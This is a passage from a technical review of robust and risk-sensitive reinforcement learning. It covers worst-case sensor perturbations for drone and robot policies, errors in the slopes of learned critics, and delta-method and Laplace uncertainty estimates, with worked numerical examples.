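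The formula can also pick the wrong observation. Suppose one drone is also 1 metre further north than the other. The north–south slope is then tiny, but the formula uses only its sign, so it shifts the drones by the full 120 metres in that direction too. They now appear about 123 metres apart, which isn't a near-collision.

A real value function adds up penalties over many steps, and a critic would probably learn a ramp instead of a jump, which can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the ramp is 20 metres wide, its slope is 0.05 per metre, so for a pair of drones on the ramp the formula predicts a fall of 120 × 0.05 = 6, even though the penalty can rise by only about 1.

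The error bounds are too loose to help with such a ramp. Even if only one drone's position is uncertain, a smooth ramp of this size has an L of at least 0.01, which gives a bound of at least 36. The bound for piecewise-linear critics is 0.05 × 85 = 4.2, where 85 metres is the distance to a corner of the box.

These figures describe the penalty, not the trained critic, and Zongo and colleagues don't report the critic's linearization error. A developer could check for this error with little compute by evaluating the critic at the predicted worst observation and at a few hundred random ones within the bounds. If the critic's value at any of them is below the linear estimate, the estimate is too optimistic.

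### Near-collisions in simulation

Zongo and colleagues use the formula to train a more robust policy. They first train an ordinary policy and its critic on accurate positions and freeze both. They then train a second policy, replacing up to half of its observations with false ones computed from the formula and the frozen critic. One penalty encourages this policy to make similar decisions from the true and false observations. A second penalty, called anchoring, keeps it close to the ordinary policy when the observation is accurate.

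The researchers averaged their results over 100 simulated episodes. With accurate positions, the two policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until about 25% of observations were corrupted, and the robust policy had almost none until about 35% were. With 95% corrupted, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy about 5.

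The evaluation describes only the kind of corruption used in training, so the test observations apparently came from the same linear formula. If so, the results show how the policies cope with the observations that the formula ranks as worst, and other errors within the same bounds might cause more near-collisions. The test may also favour the robust policy. If the formula used the frozen critic again, the errors were tailored to the ordinary policy, which that critic was trained to evaluate.

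Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their policy only with an ordinary one. Their results therefore show that this kind of training helps, but not that it works better than another robust method, such as training with random sensor noise. They also corrupted each step independently, whereas a real GPS position can drift steadily away from the true one. They expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as errors become more persistent.

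They do prove a bound on the loss that doesn't depend on the linearization:

γR/(1 − γ) × Q_max √(2B)

R is the share of corrupted observations, Q_max is the largest possible absolute action value, and B limits the average KL divergence between the policy's decisions from true and worst-case observations. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, the bound is 4.9 Q_max. Two values can't differ by more than 2 Q_max, so for these values of γ and R the bound is informative only if B is below about 0.0017.

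### False readings and real positions

The formula also treats the false observation as true. V at the false observation is the drone's expected return if all the drones really were where they appear to be. But a sensor error leaves the drones where they are and does harm only by changing what the policy does.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out this mismatch in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The quantity to minimize is Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the policy chooses after seeing the false observation ŝ.

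The two quantities can rank observations in opposite orders. If a neighbour 150 metres ahead appears to be 30 metres away, the drone will probably slow down. If it appears to be 270 metres away, the drone may keep its speed or accelerate. The first observation has the lower value, but the second may well be more dangerous. False alarms can also cause harm, for instance when a drone slows down in front of another. The formula's observations did mislead the ordinary policy, as the 18 near-collisions per episode show.

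A linear estimate can fail even when it uses the right quantity, Q(s, π(ŝ)). For a continuous action, the chain rule gives the slope of this quantity with respect to the observation ŝ as the slope of Q with respect to the action times the slope of the policy with respect to the observation. As with motor noise, the first factor is close to zero near a peak of Q, so the linear estimate would predict almost no loss even if the policy reacts strongly to sensor errors. Zhang and colleagues instead take several small steps and recompute the slope after each one.

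### Refitting the critic for the test

The measured risk also depends on the critic used to choose the sensor errors. Zhang and colleagues tested PPO policies on three simulated robots, adding small, bounded errors to the sensor readings. They chose the errors at random, with the critic from training, or with a new critic fitted after training.

To fit the new critic, they ran the finished policy and learned its action values from those runs. They also penalized the critic when a small change in the action sharply changed its output. The table shows the average return over 50 runs.

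| Robot | No errors | Random errors | Errors chosen by training critic | Errors chosen by refitted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 779 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,036 |

Sensor errors chosen using the walker's training critic reduced its return by less than 1%, less than random errors did. Errors chosen using the refitted critic reduced it by 80%.

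Part of the gap comes from the mismatch described above, because PPO learns V rather than Q. DDPG learns Q during training, so it allows a fairer comparison. With DDPG policies, sensor errors computed from the refitted critic caused larger losses than those computed from the training critic on three of five tasks. The difference was clearest in pendulum balancing, where the return stayed at the maximum of 1,000 with the training critic and fell to 92 with the refitted one. On the ant and a reaching task, errors computed from the training critic caused slightly larger losses.

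Fresh data alone didn't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the critic without the smoothness penalty, the PPO hopper's return fell only to 2,757, a smaller drop than with the training critic, and the DDPG pendulum still scored 1,000. On the humanoid, however, leaving out the penalty led to a larger drop. A critic needs good slopes to find the worst-case sensor error, and accurate values don't guarantee them, as the next section explains.

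Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, repeated the comparison for policies trained on recorded data. They refitted the critic on 10,000 steps from the test environment. Averaged over three robots, the score of TD3+BC, a popular method, fell by 57% when the sensor errors came from the training critic, 63% when they came from the refitted critic, and 18% when they were random. On the walker alone, however, TD3+BC lost more with the training critic (41% against 34%), while CQL, another method, lost much more with the refitted one (75% against 34%).

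No single critic always gives the strictest test, so it makes sense to use several and keep the lowest return. Any error within the bounds shows that the worst case is at least that bad, apart from sampling noise, but failing to find a harmful error does not prove that none exists.

Zhang and colleagues also trained PPO on observations chosen to minimize V, much as the drone study does. When half of the training steps used such observations, the policies became nearly useless even without sensor errors, and the hopper's return fell from 3,168 to 174. Anchoring may explain why the drone policy did not fail this way. When Zongo and colleagues removed the anchoring penalty but kept the other penalty, near-collisions were frequent even with accurate positions.

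### Bounds on the policy's output

A developer can calculate the range of actions that any observation within the bounds could produce, instead of searching for a bad observation. The software passes a range of inputs through the policy network layer by layer, replacing each nonlinear unit with simpler upper and lower limits. The result holds for every error within the bounds, not just those near one point, but the calculated range may be wider than the true one. Zhang and colleagues used such ranges to penalize policies that react strongly to small errors. In the test using the refitted critic, this penalty raised the PPO walker's return from 914 to 2,168 and the humanoid's from 1,036 to 4,707.

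They justify the penalty with a bound on the loss in value. The bound is a constant times the largest change, across states, in the policy's action probabilities. This change is measured by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant and replaces the largest change with an average over states. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000. The discounted returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if the average total variation is below 1%.

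Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other robust training methods. Each bound contains the same term for the change in action probabilities, which helps explain why adding Zhang and colleagues' penalty to either method makes it more robust.

They also turn robustness into a constraint, much like a cost limit. Sensor errors may reduce the return by at most a chosen share, and a multiplier enforces that limit. To make this practical, they drop one term of the bound and replace the true maximum with the largest rewards or advantages seen in recent runs, so the limit is no longer guaranteed. On the hopper, a policy trained with a limit of 20% lost 43% of its return in the hardest test.

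### Reweighting recorded runs

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, a second paper by the same researchers (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), estimates the worst-case return from runs the developer has already collected. They start from the range of possible policy outputs. For each recorded action that was better than average, they calculate the lowest probability that a sensor error could give that action, and for each one that was worse than average, they calculate the highest.

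They then weight each run by how much more or less likely it would be under these probabilities. If the policy took a good action with probability 0.5 and an error could reduce this to 0.4, that step contributes a factor of 0.8. The factors multiply along the run, so the estimate includes the combined effect of many errors, which a gradient at one state can't measure directly.

However, the products quickly become extreme. A hundred factors of 0.8 give a weight of about 0.0000000002. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run, rescale the weights, and increase the size of the errors gradually during training. The result is still an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. The method finds the worst probability for each action separately, and there may be no single false observation that produces all of them.

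Both papers tested every policy against 2,328 differently configured programs that learn which sensor errors reduce its return most. The table shows the return without errors and then the lowest return in any of these tests. For the constraint, it shows the variant with the best worst case on each robot.

| Robot | Fixed penalty on policy changes | Reweighted runs | Robustness as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
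| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 4,983 / 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker | 6,129 / 401 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

Both newer methods did better in the worst case than the fixed penalty on all three robots, but their ordinary return was somewhat lower on the hopper and the walker. Neither paper includes a policy trained with the drone study's one-gradient formula.

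The number of tests mattered. Andam and colleagues compared the most damaging 5% of one type of test program across six training methods and found little overlap. A policy can therefore look robust because the evaluation left out the settings in which it would have failed. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 configurations, while the drone study apparently used one formula. Thorough testing, however, takes about 1,400 processor-hours for each method on each robot.

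### Guaranteed returns

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a minimum return could not be guaranteed for most tasks, because the environment's response to a changed action is too complicated to bound. They could guarantee one only in simple cases, such as the video game Pong, where they proved that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter any of the policy's actions in the tested runs and so could not change the score.

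*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) calculates guaranteed lower bounds on expected exponential utility, the quantity behind entropic risk. The bounds apply to smoothed policies, which add random noise to each observation before choosing an action. With enough noise, a small sensor error hardly changes the distribution of the noisy observations, which limits how much the distribution of returns can change. The paper finds the worst such change by solving a convex optimization problem, so it doesn't need a critic's gradient.

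In its experiments, which included a machine-replacement problem, making the agent more risk-averse during training raised the guaranteed utility at first. Beyond a certain point it lowered the guarantee, because the policy became too cautious to earn much even without sensor errors.

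## Learned critics with accurate values and wrong slopes

Every method that differentiates a critic needs the critic's slope to be right, but developers usually train critics only to predict values. Standard training reduces the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state. The slope of Q does not appear in this formula. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, illustrate the problem with two curves fitted to the same points on a bell-shaped function. Both curves pass exactly through every point, but they can have quite different slopes there. More data reduces the gaps between the points without closing them.

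### A ripple of one hundredth

Suppose a critic outputs the true action value plus 0.01 sin(1000a), where a is the action. The added term changes the value by at most 0.01, but its slope, 10 cos(1000a), can be as large as 10.

If the true action value is flat and the policy chooses a = 0, motor noise causes no variance in the true value. With a critic slope of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the delta method gives a variance of 10² × 0.1² = 1.0. The variance of the critic's ripple is only about 0.00005, because the noise covers many full waves and a sine wave of amplitude 0.01 has a variance of 0.01²/2.

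The slope-based estimate can also be too low. If the true slope is 3, the variance should be 0.09, but the estimate ranges from 0, where the ripple's slope is −3, to 1.69, where the ripple's slope is 10. Adding the curvature makes the error larger. At the top of a wave, where the curvature is −10,000, the second-order formula gives a variance of 5,000.

A safety layer that linearizes a critic has the same problem. Suppose the predicted harm is 0.1 above its limit and the true slope is 1, so the layer should reduce the action by 0.1. Where the ripple adds 10 to the slope, the layer reduces the action by only 0.1/11 ≈ 0.009. Where the ripple subtracts 10, the slope is −9 and the layer increases the action.

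Sampling the critic's values is much safer. If the critic is within e of the true value at every action, its error has a standard deviation of at most e, so the standard deviation of its values is within e of the true one, apart from sampling noise. For the ripple, this difference is at most 0.01.

To limit the slope error as well, a developer needs a limit on curvature. Suppose the value error is at most e and its curvature at most M. If the error has a slope of g at some action, it changes by at least g²/(2M) before the slope can fall to zero. Since it can't change by more than 2e,

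g ≤ 2√(eM)

With e = 0.01 and M = 4, the slope error is at most 0.4. For the ripple, M is 10,000, so the bound rises to 20. Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty discourages ripples like this one, and it made their refitted critic better at finding harmful sensor errors.

A critic can also smooth away a real cliff. For the robot on the ledge, the action value falls from 1 to −10 at a = 0.2. Suppose the training actions were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so only 0.003% of them went over the edge. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere then has a root-mean-square error of only 0.06 on the training actions. If the motors later have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true variance of the action value is 2.69, but estimates from the critic's slope and from sampling its values are both zero. Sampling the critic protects against ripples in its output, but it can't reveal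 a cliff that the critic never learned.

### Training the critic on slopes

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, show why slope errors matter for training. For a deterministic policy, they prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most

L/(1 − γ) × E‖∇Q − ∇Q̂‖

Here Q̂ is the critic, both gradients are with respect to the action, and L limits how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters. The average is over the states the policy visits. The bound doesn't include the value error. With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and an average slope error of 0.1, the bound is 10.

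Their algorithm, MAGE, therefore trains the critic to reduce

‖∇δ‖ + λ|δ|

where ∇δ is the slope of the temporal-difference error with respect to the action. Computing it requires knowing how the action changes both the reward and the next state, so MAGE learns a differentiable model of the environment. The second term, the ordinary error with a small weight, turned out to be necessary. Without it, the critic for a simulated pendulum quickly became flat, with a slope near zero everywhere, even when D'Oro and Jaśkowski used the exact physics. They don't know why.

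The MAGE paper also measured the slope error directly, again on the pendulum with exact physics. It held a random policy fixed, calculated the true slopes by differentiating the simulated returns, and compared them with the critic's. MAGE's critic became steadily more accurate at predicting the slopes, while a critic trained on the ordinary error failed completely. This is direct evidence about risk estimates, because the delta method would use those same slopes. However, it comes from four runs on one simple task, and the slopes may be less accurate when the agent has to learn the physics.

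The other experiments show only how well the agents learned. In the first 100,000 steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as three other methods on every task. On HalfCheetah, its best average return was 9,661 after 3 million steps, about the same as TD3's 9,637 after 10 million. MAGE took about twice as long to train as the same model-based method without the slope term.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that ordinary methods learn reasonably good policies from such poor slopes. These methods may work because a policy update averages slopes over many states, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. The delta method squares the slope in each state, so the errors can't cancel. For example, the ripple's slope averages zero over many actions, but its squared slope averages 50, which adds 0.5 to the average variance estimate at σ = 0.1. A critic that trains a good policy may still give a poor estimate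 of the variance. Even with perfect slopes, the delta method would miss the variance at a smooth peak, because the slope there is zero.

Balduzzi and Ghifary's earlier method, GProp (2015), doesn't need a model of the environment. As D'Oro and Jaśkowski describe it, GProp estimates slopes from noisy perturbations and trains an extra network to output them. They argue that differentiating the critic is simpler and more effective, but they did not test the two methods against each other.

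### Two evaluations instead of a derivative

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the critic's training unchanged and replace its derivative with a difference between two values:

u × (Q(s, a + μu) − Q(s, a)) / μ

Here u is a random direction drawn from a standard normal distribution, and μ sets the typical distance between the two actions. Averaged over u, this expression equals the exact slope of the critic after Gaussian smoothing. With μ = 0.1, the smoothing removes almost all of the ripple's false slope.

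They prove a bound on the error of the resulting policy gradient. For a single motor, the part of the bound that comes from the slope estimate is

ε/μ + Gμ

where ε is the critic's root-mean-square value error at the perturbed actions, and G limits the curvature of the true action value. The first term shrinks as the two actions move apart, while the second grows because the smoothed function differs more from the original. With ε = 0.01 and G = 4, the bound is about 10 at μ = 0.001, 0.5 at μ = 0.1, and at its lowest, 0.4, at μ = 0.05. So an accurate value does guarantee a fairly accurate slope here, as long as the true function is smooth and the two actions are far enough apart.

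The drawback is sampling noise. If the critic is a straight line with a slope of 3, a single draw of u gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 4.2. The algorithm uses one draw per state and relies on averaging over a batch of 256 states.

In tests on six simulated robots with ten seeds each, the new method did significantly better than both TD3 and soft actor-critic on three and about equally well on the others. On the swimmer it reached an average return of 123, compared with 60 for TD3, but its results varied widely between seeds. Saglam and Kalogerias say they kept everything else the same as in TD3, so they attribute the gains to the new gradient. But they list a learning rate of 0.00005 for their own actor and 0.0003 for the other networks, which might explain part of the difference.

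The paper did not measure slope errors, so its results show that the method learned better, but not that its slopes were more accurate. A further test delayed the rewards, added noise to them or randomly replaced half of them with zero. The method then learned more slowly on some robots, including the hopper and the walker. The paper suggests that disturbed rewards distort the critic's values, which the method uses directly.

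To estimate variance, a developer could set μ to the size of the motor noise. The values Q(s, a + μu) would then be the samples needed to compute the variance directly, so the developer would not need to turn them into a slope first.

### Smoothing inside the Bellman equation

Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, change what the critic learns as well as how the actor uses it. The Bellman equation is the recursion that defines the action value in terms of the reward and the next action value. They add Gaussian noise to the next action:

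Q_σ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q_σ(s′, π(s′) + σw)]

Here w is standard normal noise. They show that Q_σ is the ordinary action value of a policy that adds this noise to every later action. Unlike Q_σ, Nachum and colleagues' smoothed action value also averages over noise in the current action. TD3 already adds noise to the next action when it trains its critic, to stabilize learning.

The actor then follows an average that contains no derivative of the critic:

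E[(ã − π(s)) Q_σ(s, ã)] / σ², with ã = π(s) + σw

This is the results-only method that Suh and colleagues tested on simulated contacts. It works for a critic with jumps, but unlike the two-point formula, it doesn't subtract the value at the unperturbed action. Suppose the critic equals 100 everywhere and σ = 0.2. The true slope is zero, and the two-point formula gives zero. A single sample from Na and Lee's formula has a standard deviation of 500, and averaging the 50 samples they use per state reduces it only to 71.

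The paper that introduced Soft DDPG shows how a jump in the reward affects the critic, using a task with one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 in a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The critic of DDPG, a standard deterministic method, learned an irregular surface with noisy slopes, while Soft DDPG's critic followed the band more closely.

An exact critic would not help DDPG in this task, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the edges of the band. Averaging the reward over noise in the action gives the actor a slope to follow. If the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and σ = 0.2, the average reward at a = 0.3 is 0.12 and rises towards the band with a slope of 0.59.

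The new Bellman equation does not explain why the learned critic was more regular. It smooths only later actions, and with a single state, those actions add the same amount to the value of every current action. The exact Q_σ therefore has the same two jumps as the ordinary action value. Steadier training targets or different training data may have made the learned critic more regular. The plots show that a critic trained in the usual way can have badly wrong slopes even in a tiny problem.

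Na and Lee also bound the bias that smoothing introduces. With m motors,

|Q − Q_σ| ≤ γL_Q σ√m / (1 − γ)

L_Q limits how fast Q_σ changes with the action. It equals L_R + γL_P R_max/(1 − γ), where L_R and L_P limit how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities change with the action, and R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.2, six motors, and L_R, L_P and R_max all equal to 1, the bound is about 4,850, although no two action values can differ by more than 200. If the action had no effect on the next state (L_P = 0), the bound would be 49. The bound also assumes that the reward has no jumps, so it doesn't cover the tasks the method was designed for.

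The experiments compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on 11 tasks, first with the usual dense rewards and then with rewards that change in steps. The walker, for instance, earned 2 points for every 0.2 units of forward progress, plus a tiny reward for staying up. The table gives average returns over five seeds for seven of the tasks. Returns with dense and stepped rewards are on different scales.

| Task | DDPG, dense | Soft DDPG, dense | DDPG, stepped | Soft DDPG, stepped |
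|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,704 | 3,742 | 191 | 272 |
| Hopper | 1,244 | 884 | 15 | 22 |
| Walker | 2,218 | 1,650 | 13 | 80 |
| Humanoid | 2,496 | 438 | 580 | 144 |
| Double pendulum | 280 | 9,343 | 14,679 | 19,284 |
| Lunar lander | 273 | −788 | 99 | 99 |
| Pendulum | −150 | −157 | 1,798 | 2,182 |

With stepped rewards, Soft DDPG did better than DDPG on nine of the 11 tasks. Its score of 80 on the walker corresponds to about 8 units of progress, compared with just over 1 unit for DDPG. Some gains were small, such as 1,698 against 1,599 on HalfCheetah, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Soft DDPG showed no gain on the lunar lander and did much worse on the humanoid.

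With dense rewards, Soft DDPG was better only on the ant and the double pendulum. Na and Lee expected it to do worse on dense-reward tasks, because smoothing adds bias where the action value is already smooth. They chose σ = 0.2 from tests on the ant, which may favour that robot. The humanoid's actions normally range only from −0.4 to 0.4, so the same noise is much larger relative to that range. This might help explain the poor results on the humanoid with both kinds of reward.

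These experiments measure returns and don't estimate risk. They also don't separate the effects of the new actor update and the noisy targets, since plain DDPG has neither. But the smoothed critic could help estimate risk if σ matched the real motor noise. Q_σ would then be the expected return of a robot whose motors keep making errors, and a developer could also sample its values with noise added to the current action.

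### Critic error in safe offline learning

An agent that learns from recorded data can't correct its critic by trying new actions, so critic errors matter more. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these errors affect two kinds of policy update.

Advantage-weighted regression imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage and τ is a constant. It uses no slope, but the exponential magnifies errors in A. If these are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the variance of the update is proportional to

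exp(s²/τ²) (exp(s²/τ²) − 1)

Doubling s from τ to 2τ increases the variance of the weights from 4.7 to about 2,900. In practice, developers cap the weights, which limits the variance but introduces bias.

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, follows the critic's slope instead. It uses one critic for reward and another for the worst future violation. FOCAL raises the predicted reward in states the second critic rates as safe and lowers the predicted violation in states it rates as unsafe. Another term keeps each action close to the recorded one. They prove that the variance of this update is at most proportional to the variance of the critic's value error, so doubling s multiplies the bound by only 4.

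This is consistent with the ripple example, where a tiny value error causes a large slope error. The proof averages the critic over actions with Gaussian noise, and part of the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of that noise. The ripple has a root-mean-square value of 0.007, so this part of the bound limits its effect on the slope to about 0.07 when the variance is 0.1, and to 7 when the variance is 0.001. With no noise, there is no limit. FOCAL's training rule differentiates the critic at the network's output without adding this noise, so the theorem describes a smoother version of the update than the one FOCAL uses.

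The experiments on FOCAL are the only ones in this section that measure safety costs. FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks, with three training runs per task. Of the seven other methods, only FISOR, which uses a slower diffusion policy, also stayed within the limit on every task. When Keswani and colleagues replaced the slope-based update with capped advantage weights on two tasks, the cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit several times.

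This suggests that the critic's slopes were good enough for safer training on those two tasks, but doesn't show that they would give accurate risk estimates. FOCAL also chooses its final action using values, not slopes. It generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a predicted violation, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. On a car navigation task, three fixed sampling widths gave costs of 1.36 to 1.63 times the limit, while narrowing the width near danger reduced the cost to 0.80 times the limit. Keswani and colleagues report that the critic still rates some unsafe actions as safe, so FOCAL can't guarantee safety in every state.

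### Planning for an uncertain slope

*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* accepts that the slope may be wrong and plans for the worst case. It considers the value's slope in the state, not in the action. If the state moves with velocity f, the value changes at a rate of ∇V·f. An error of length at most ε in the slope can change this rate by at most ε‖f‖. With ε = 0.5 and a speed of 3, the error is at most 1.5. The paper combines this with possible errors in the model of the environment, which leads to a penalty of approximately

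ε‖f + ηΣΣᵀ∇V‖

where Σ is the size of the random disturbances and η expresses how much the developer distrusts the model.

In the simplest problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the value function is normally quadratic, so a second-order expansion is exact. The paper proves that neither holds for any ε above zero, because the length of a vector is not a quadratic function of its components. The best controller is also no longer linear.

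The paper tests the idea by adding a similar penalty to TD3 on a simulated pendulum, with ten seeds. The penalty made training much steadier, whereas ordinary TD3 repeatedly collapsed on some seeds. The paper then tests the trained policies with noise added to their actions. The penalized policies had a higher average return without noise and varied less between seeds, but the average for ordinary TD3 fell slightly more slowly as the noise increased. Protecting against wrong slopes therefore did not clearly make the policies more robust to action noise.

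The experiment does not show how wrong the critic's slopes were. The algorithm replaces ε with a fixed weight of 0.01 and uses known dynamics to calculate the penalty. To use ε as a real safety margin, a developer would need to estimate the slope error, perhaps from uncertainty about the critic's weights, which the next section covers.

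## Uncertainty estimated from parameter gradients and linear confidence bounds

A critic's weights come from limited data, so they are themselves uncertain. The delta method turns that doubt into a variance for any prediction. If Σ is the covariance of the weights and g lists the slope of the prediction with respect to each weight, then

Var(prediction) ≈ gᵀΣg

This measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. Like the disagreement between BCPPO's critics, it leaves out the randomness of the return.

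*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) gives a medical example. A model estimates the one-year survival rate θ, and a doctor wants the ten-year rate θ¹⁰. If 90 of 100 patients survive the first year, θ is estimated at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the ten-year rate at 0.35. The slope of θ¹⁰ at this estimate is 10θ⁹ ≈ 3.9, so the linear approximation gives the ten-year rate a standard deviation of 3.9 × 0.03 ≈ 0.12. If 9 of 10 patients survive instead, that standard deviation rises to 0.37, and a range of two standard deviations either side of the estimate runs from −0.39 to 1.08, which includes values that are impossible for a probability.

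### Shortcuts for the covariance matrix

The weight covariance Σ usually comes from the curvature of the training loss. The data determine the weights well where the loss rises steeply around the fitted values, and poorly where it is flat, since many other values would fit almost as well. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as normally distributed around the fitted values, with the inverse of the curvature matrix as Σ.

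The full curvature matrix is too large for most networks, so the approximation that needs the least computation keeps only its diagonal, one number per weight. Schmitt and colleagues point out that Adam already stores suitable numbers during training, so computing each variance takes little more than one extra gradient. But a diagonal matrix leaves out the links between weights. Suppose a linear critic has two inputs, and both equal 1 in all 100 training examples. The data determine the sum of the two weights but contain no information about their difference. With a noise variance of 1 and a mild penalty on large weights (which adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the curvature matrix), the correct variance is 0.01 for the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 for the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The diagonal version gives 0.02 for both.

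*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) instead computes only a few leading eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, which are the combinations of weights that the data determine best. The remaining combinations are the most uncertain. The method assigns a variance of 1/(Nλ) to any combination about which the data contain no information, where N is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With N = 60,000 and λ = 0.01, this variance is 0.0017. Adding examples reduces it even if they are irrelevant to that combination. Using only the leading eigenvectors introduces almost no error when the smallest eigenvalue is close to λ. In tests on two image classifiers, the uncertainties were somewhat informative, since false positives had higher values on average than true positives.

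Even the full matrix describes only one solution. Suppose every staircase in the training data has a yellow edge. Two critics could fit the data equally well if one learned to predict low returns near yellow edges and the other near drops in the floor. At an unmarked staircase, the first predicts a return of 10 and the second −100. If the two are equally plausible, the variance is 55² = 3,025. A Laplace approximation around the first critic covers only small changes to its weights, so it could easily give a variance near zero.

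The Laplace approximation assumes a single best solution with a quadratic shape around it, which neural networks rarely have. Schmitt and colleagues show that, under weaker assumptions, a related choice of Σ approximates how much the prediction would vary if the developer removed one training example at random and retrained from nearby weights. This is a narrower kind of uncertainty, since removing one picture of a yellow edge would not turn the first critic into the second.

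### An unfamiliar input with familiar features

Many critics end in a linear layer, so that Q = φᵀw, where φ is a list of features computed by the earlier layers and w holds the final weights. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, treat the features as fixed and use the standard variance from least squares:

Var(Q) = φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

Φ has one row of features per training example, and the noise in the training targets has variance 1. Since Q is linear in w, its first-order expansion in w has no remainder. The formula is still approximate because it ignores uncertainty about the features.

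Suppose the delivery robot's critic has two features and was trained on 100 corridor states with features (1, 0) and 25 doorway states with features (0, 1). The variance for features (x, y) is then x²/100 + y²/25.

| Input | Features | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Doorway | (0, 1) | 0.04 |
| New room that strongly activates both features | (3, 3) | 0.45 |
| Staircase that the network maps to the corridor's features | (1, 0) | 0.01 |
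| Dark room that hardly activates either feature | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.0005 |

The formula assigns high uncertainty to the first new room. But the robot has never seen a staircase, so the network hasn't learned to distinguish a drop from a flat floor. At the staircase, the critic predicts the same return as in the corridor, 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, although the robot is about to fall and earn −100. The dark room gets an even smaller variance than the corridor because its features are small, and the variance depends on their size as well as their direction.

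O'Donoghue and colleagues consider it an advantage that a network gives similar features to states that differ only in irrelevant ways. An agent exploring a video game then doesn't waste time on every change of background. The same property can be a serious weakness in a risk estimate, because past rewards determine which differences the network ignores, and in this example none of those rewards came from a fall.

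### Passing uncertainty back through time

Least squares treats the training targets as measurements, but a critic's target includes the critic's own prediction for the next state. If the robot has visited a state 10,000 times, the last-layer variance there may be only 0.0001. But if the critic overestimates the next state's value by 20, it will overestimate this state's value by 19.8 at γ = 0.99, however many more times the robot visits it.

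The Uncertainty Bellman Equation addresses this by passing uncertainty backwards, as ordinary value learning does with rewards:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ²E[u(s′, a′)]

Here u is the estimated variance of the action value, and ν is the local uncertainty, which O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate with the last-layer formula. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If ν is 0.01 at every step and γ = 0.99, u is 0.50. If a state two steps ahead had a local uncertainty of 100, u would rise by about 96, which would give the agent some warning. Because the staircase's local uncertainty is only 0.01, the agent would get no warning of it.

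Earlier exploration methods typically added standard deviations instead of variances. For a chain of ten rewards with independent errors, this overstates the uncertainty by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The agent would have to try that chain ten times as often as a single reward with the same overall uncertainty before their exploration bonuses matched.

Errors at successive steps aren't always independent, though. If all corridor states have the same features, a linear model of their rewards makes the same error in each. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the discounted sum of errors over a long run has a standard deviation of 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10, while the equation gives √0.50 = 0.71.

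In the simplest setting, where the agent never returns to a state within a run and the mean rewards are bounded, the paper proves that u is at least as large as the true variance of the action value. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning violates several of the proof's assumptions, and they call their algorithm a heuristic.

"The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration" (2018) tested its uncertainty estimate, u, on 57 Atari games by changing only how DQN, then a standard algorithm, explores. The median score rose from 79% of an expert human's score to 95%, and to 126% in a version that passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. The paper also tuned the overall scale of u to improve the scores. The results show u was useful for choosing what to explore, but the paper did not check whether its scale was correct.

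### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Another cheap measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between two critics. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, combined it with a linearization in the action. Soft actor-critic already trains two critics from different starting weights, so the extra computation is negligible. For predictions Q₁ and Q₂, the mean and standard deviation are

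m = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 and σ = |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

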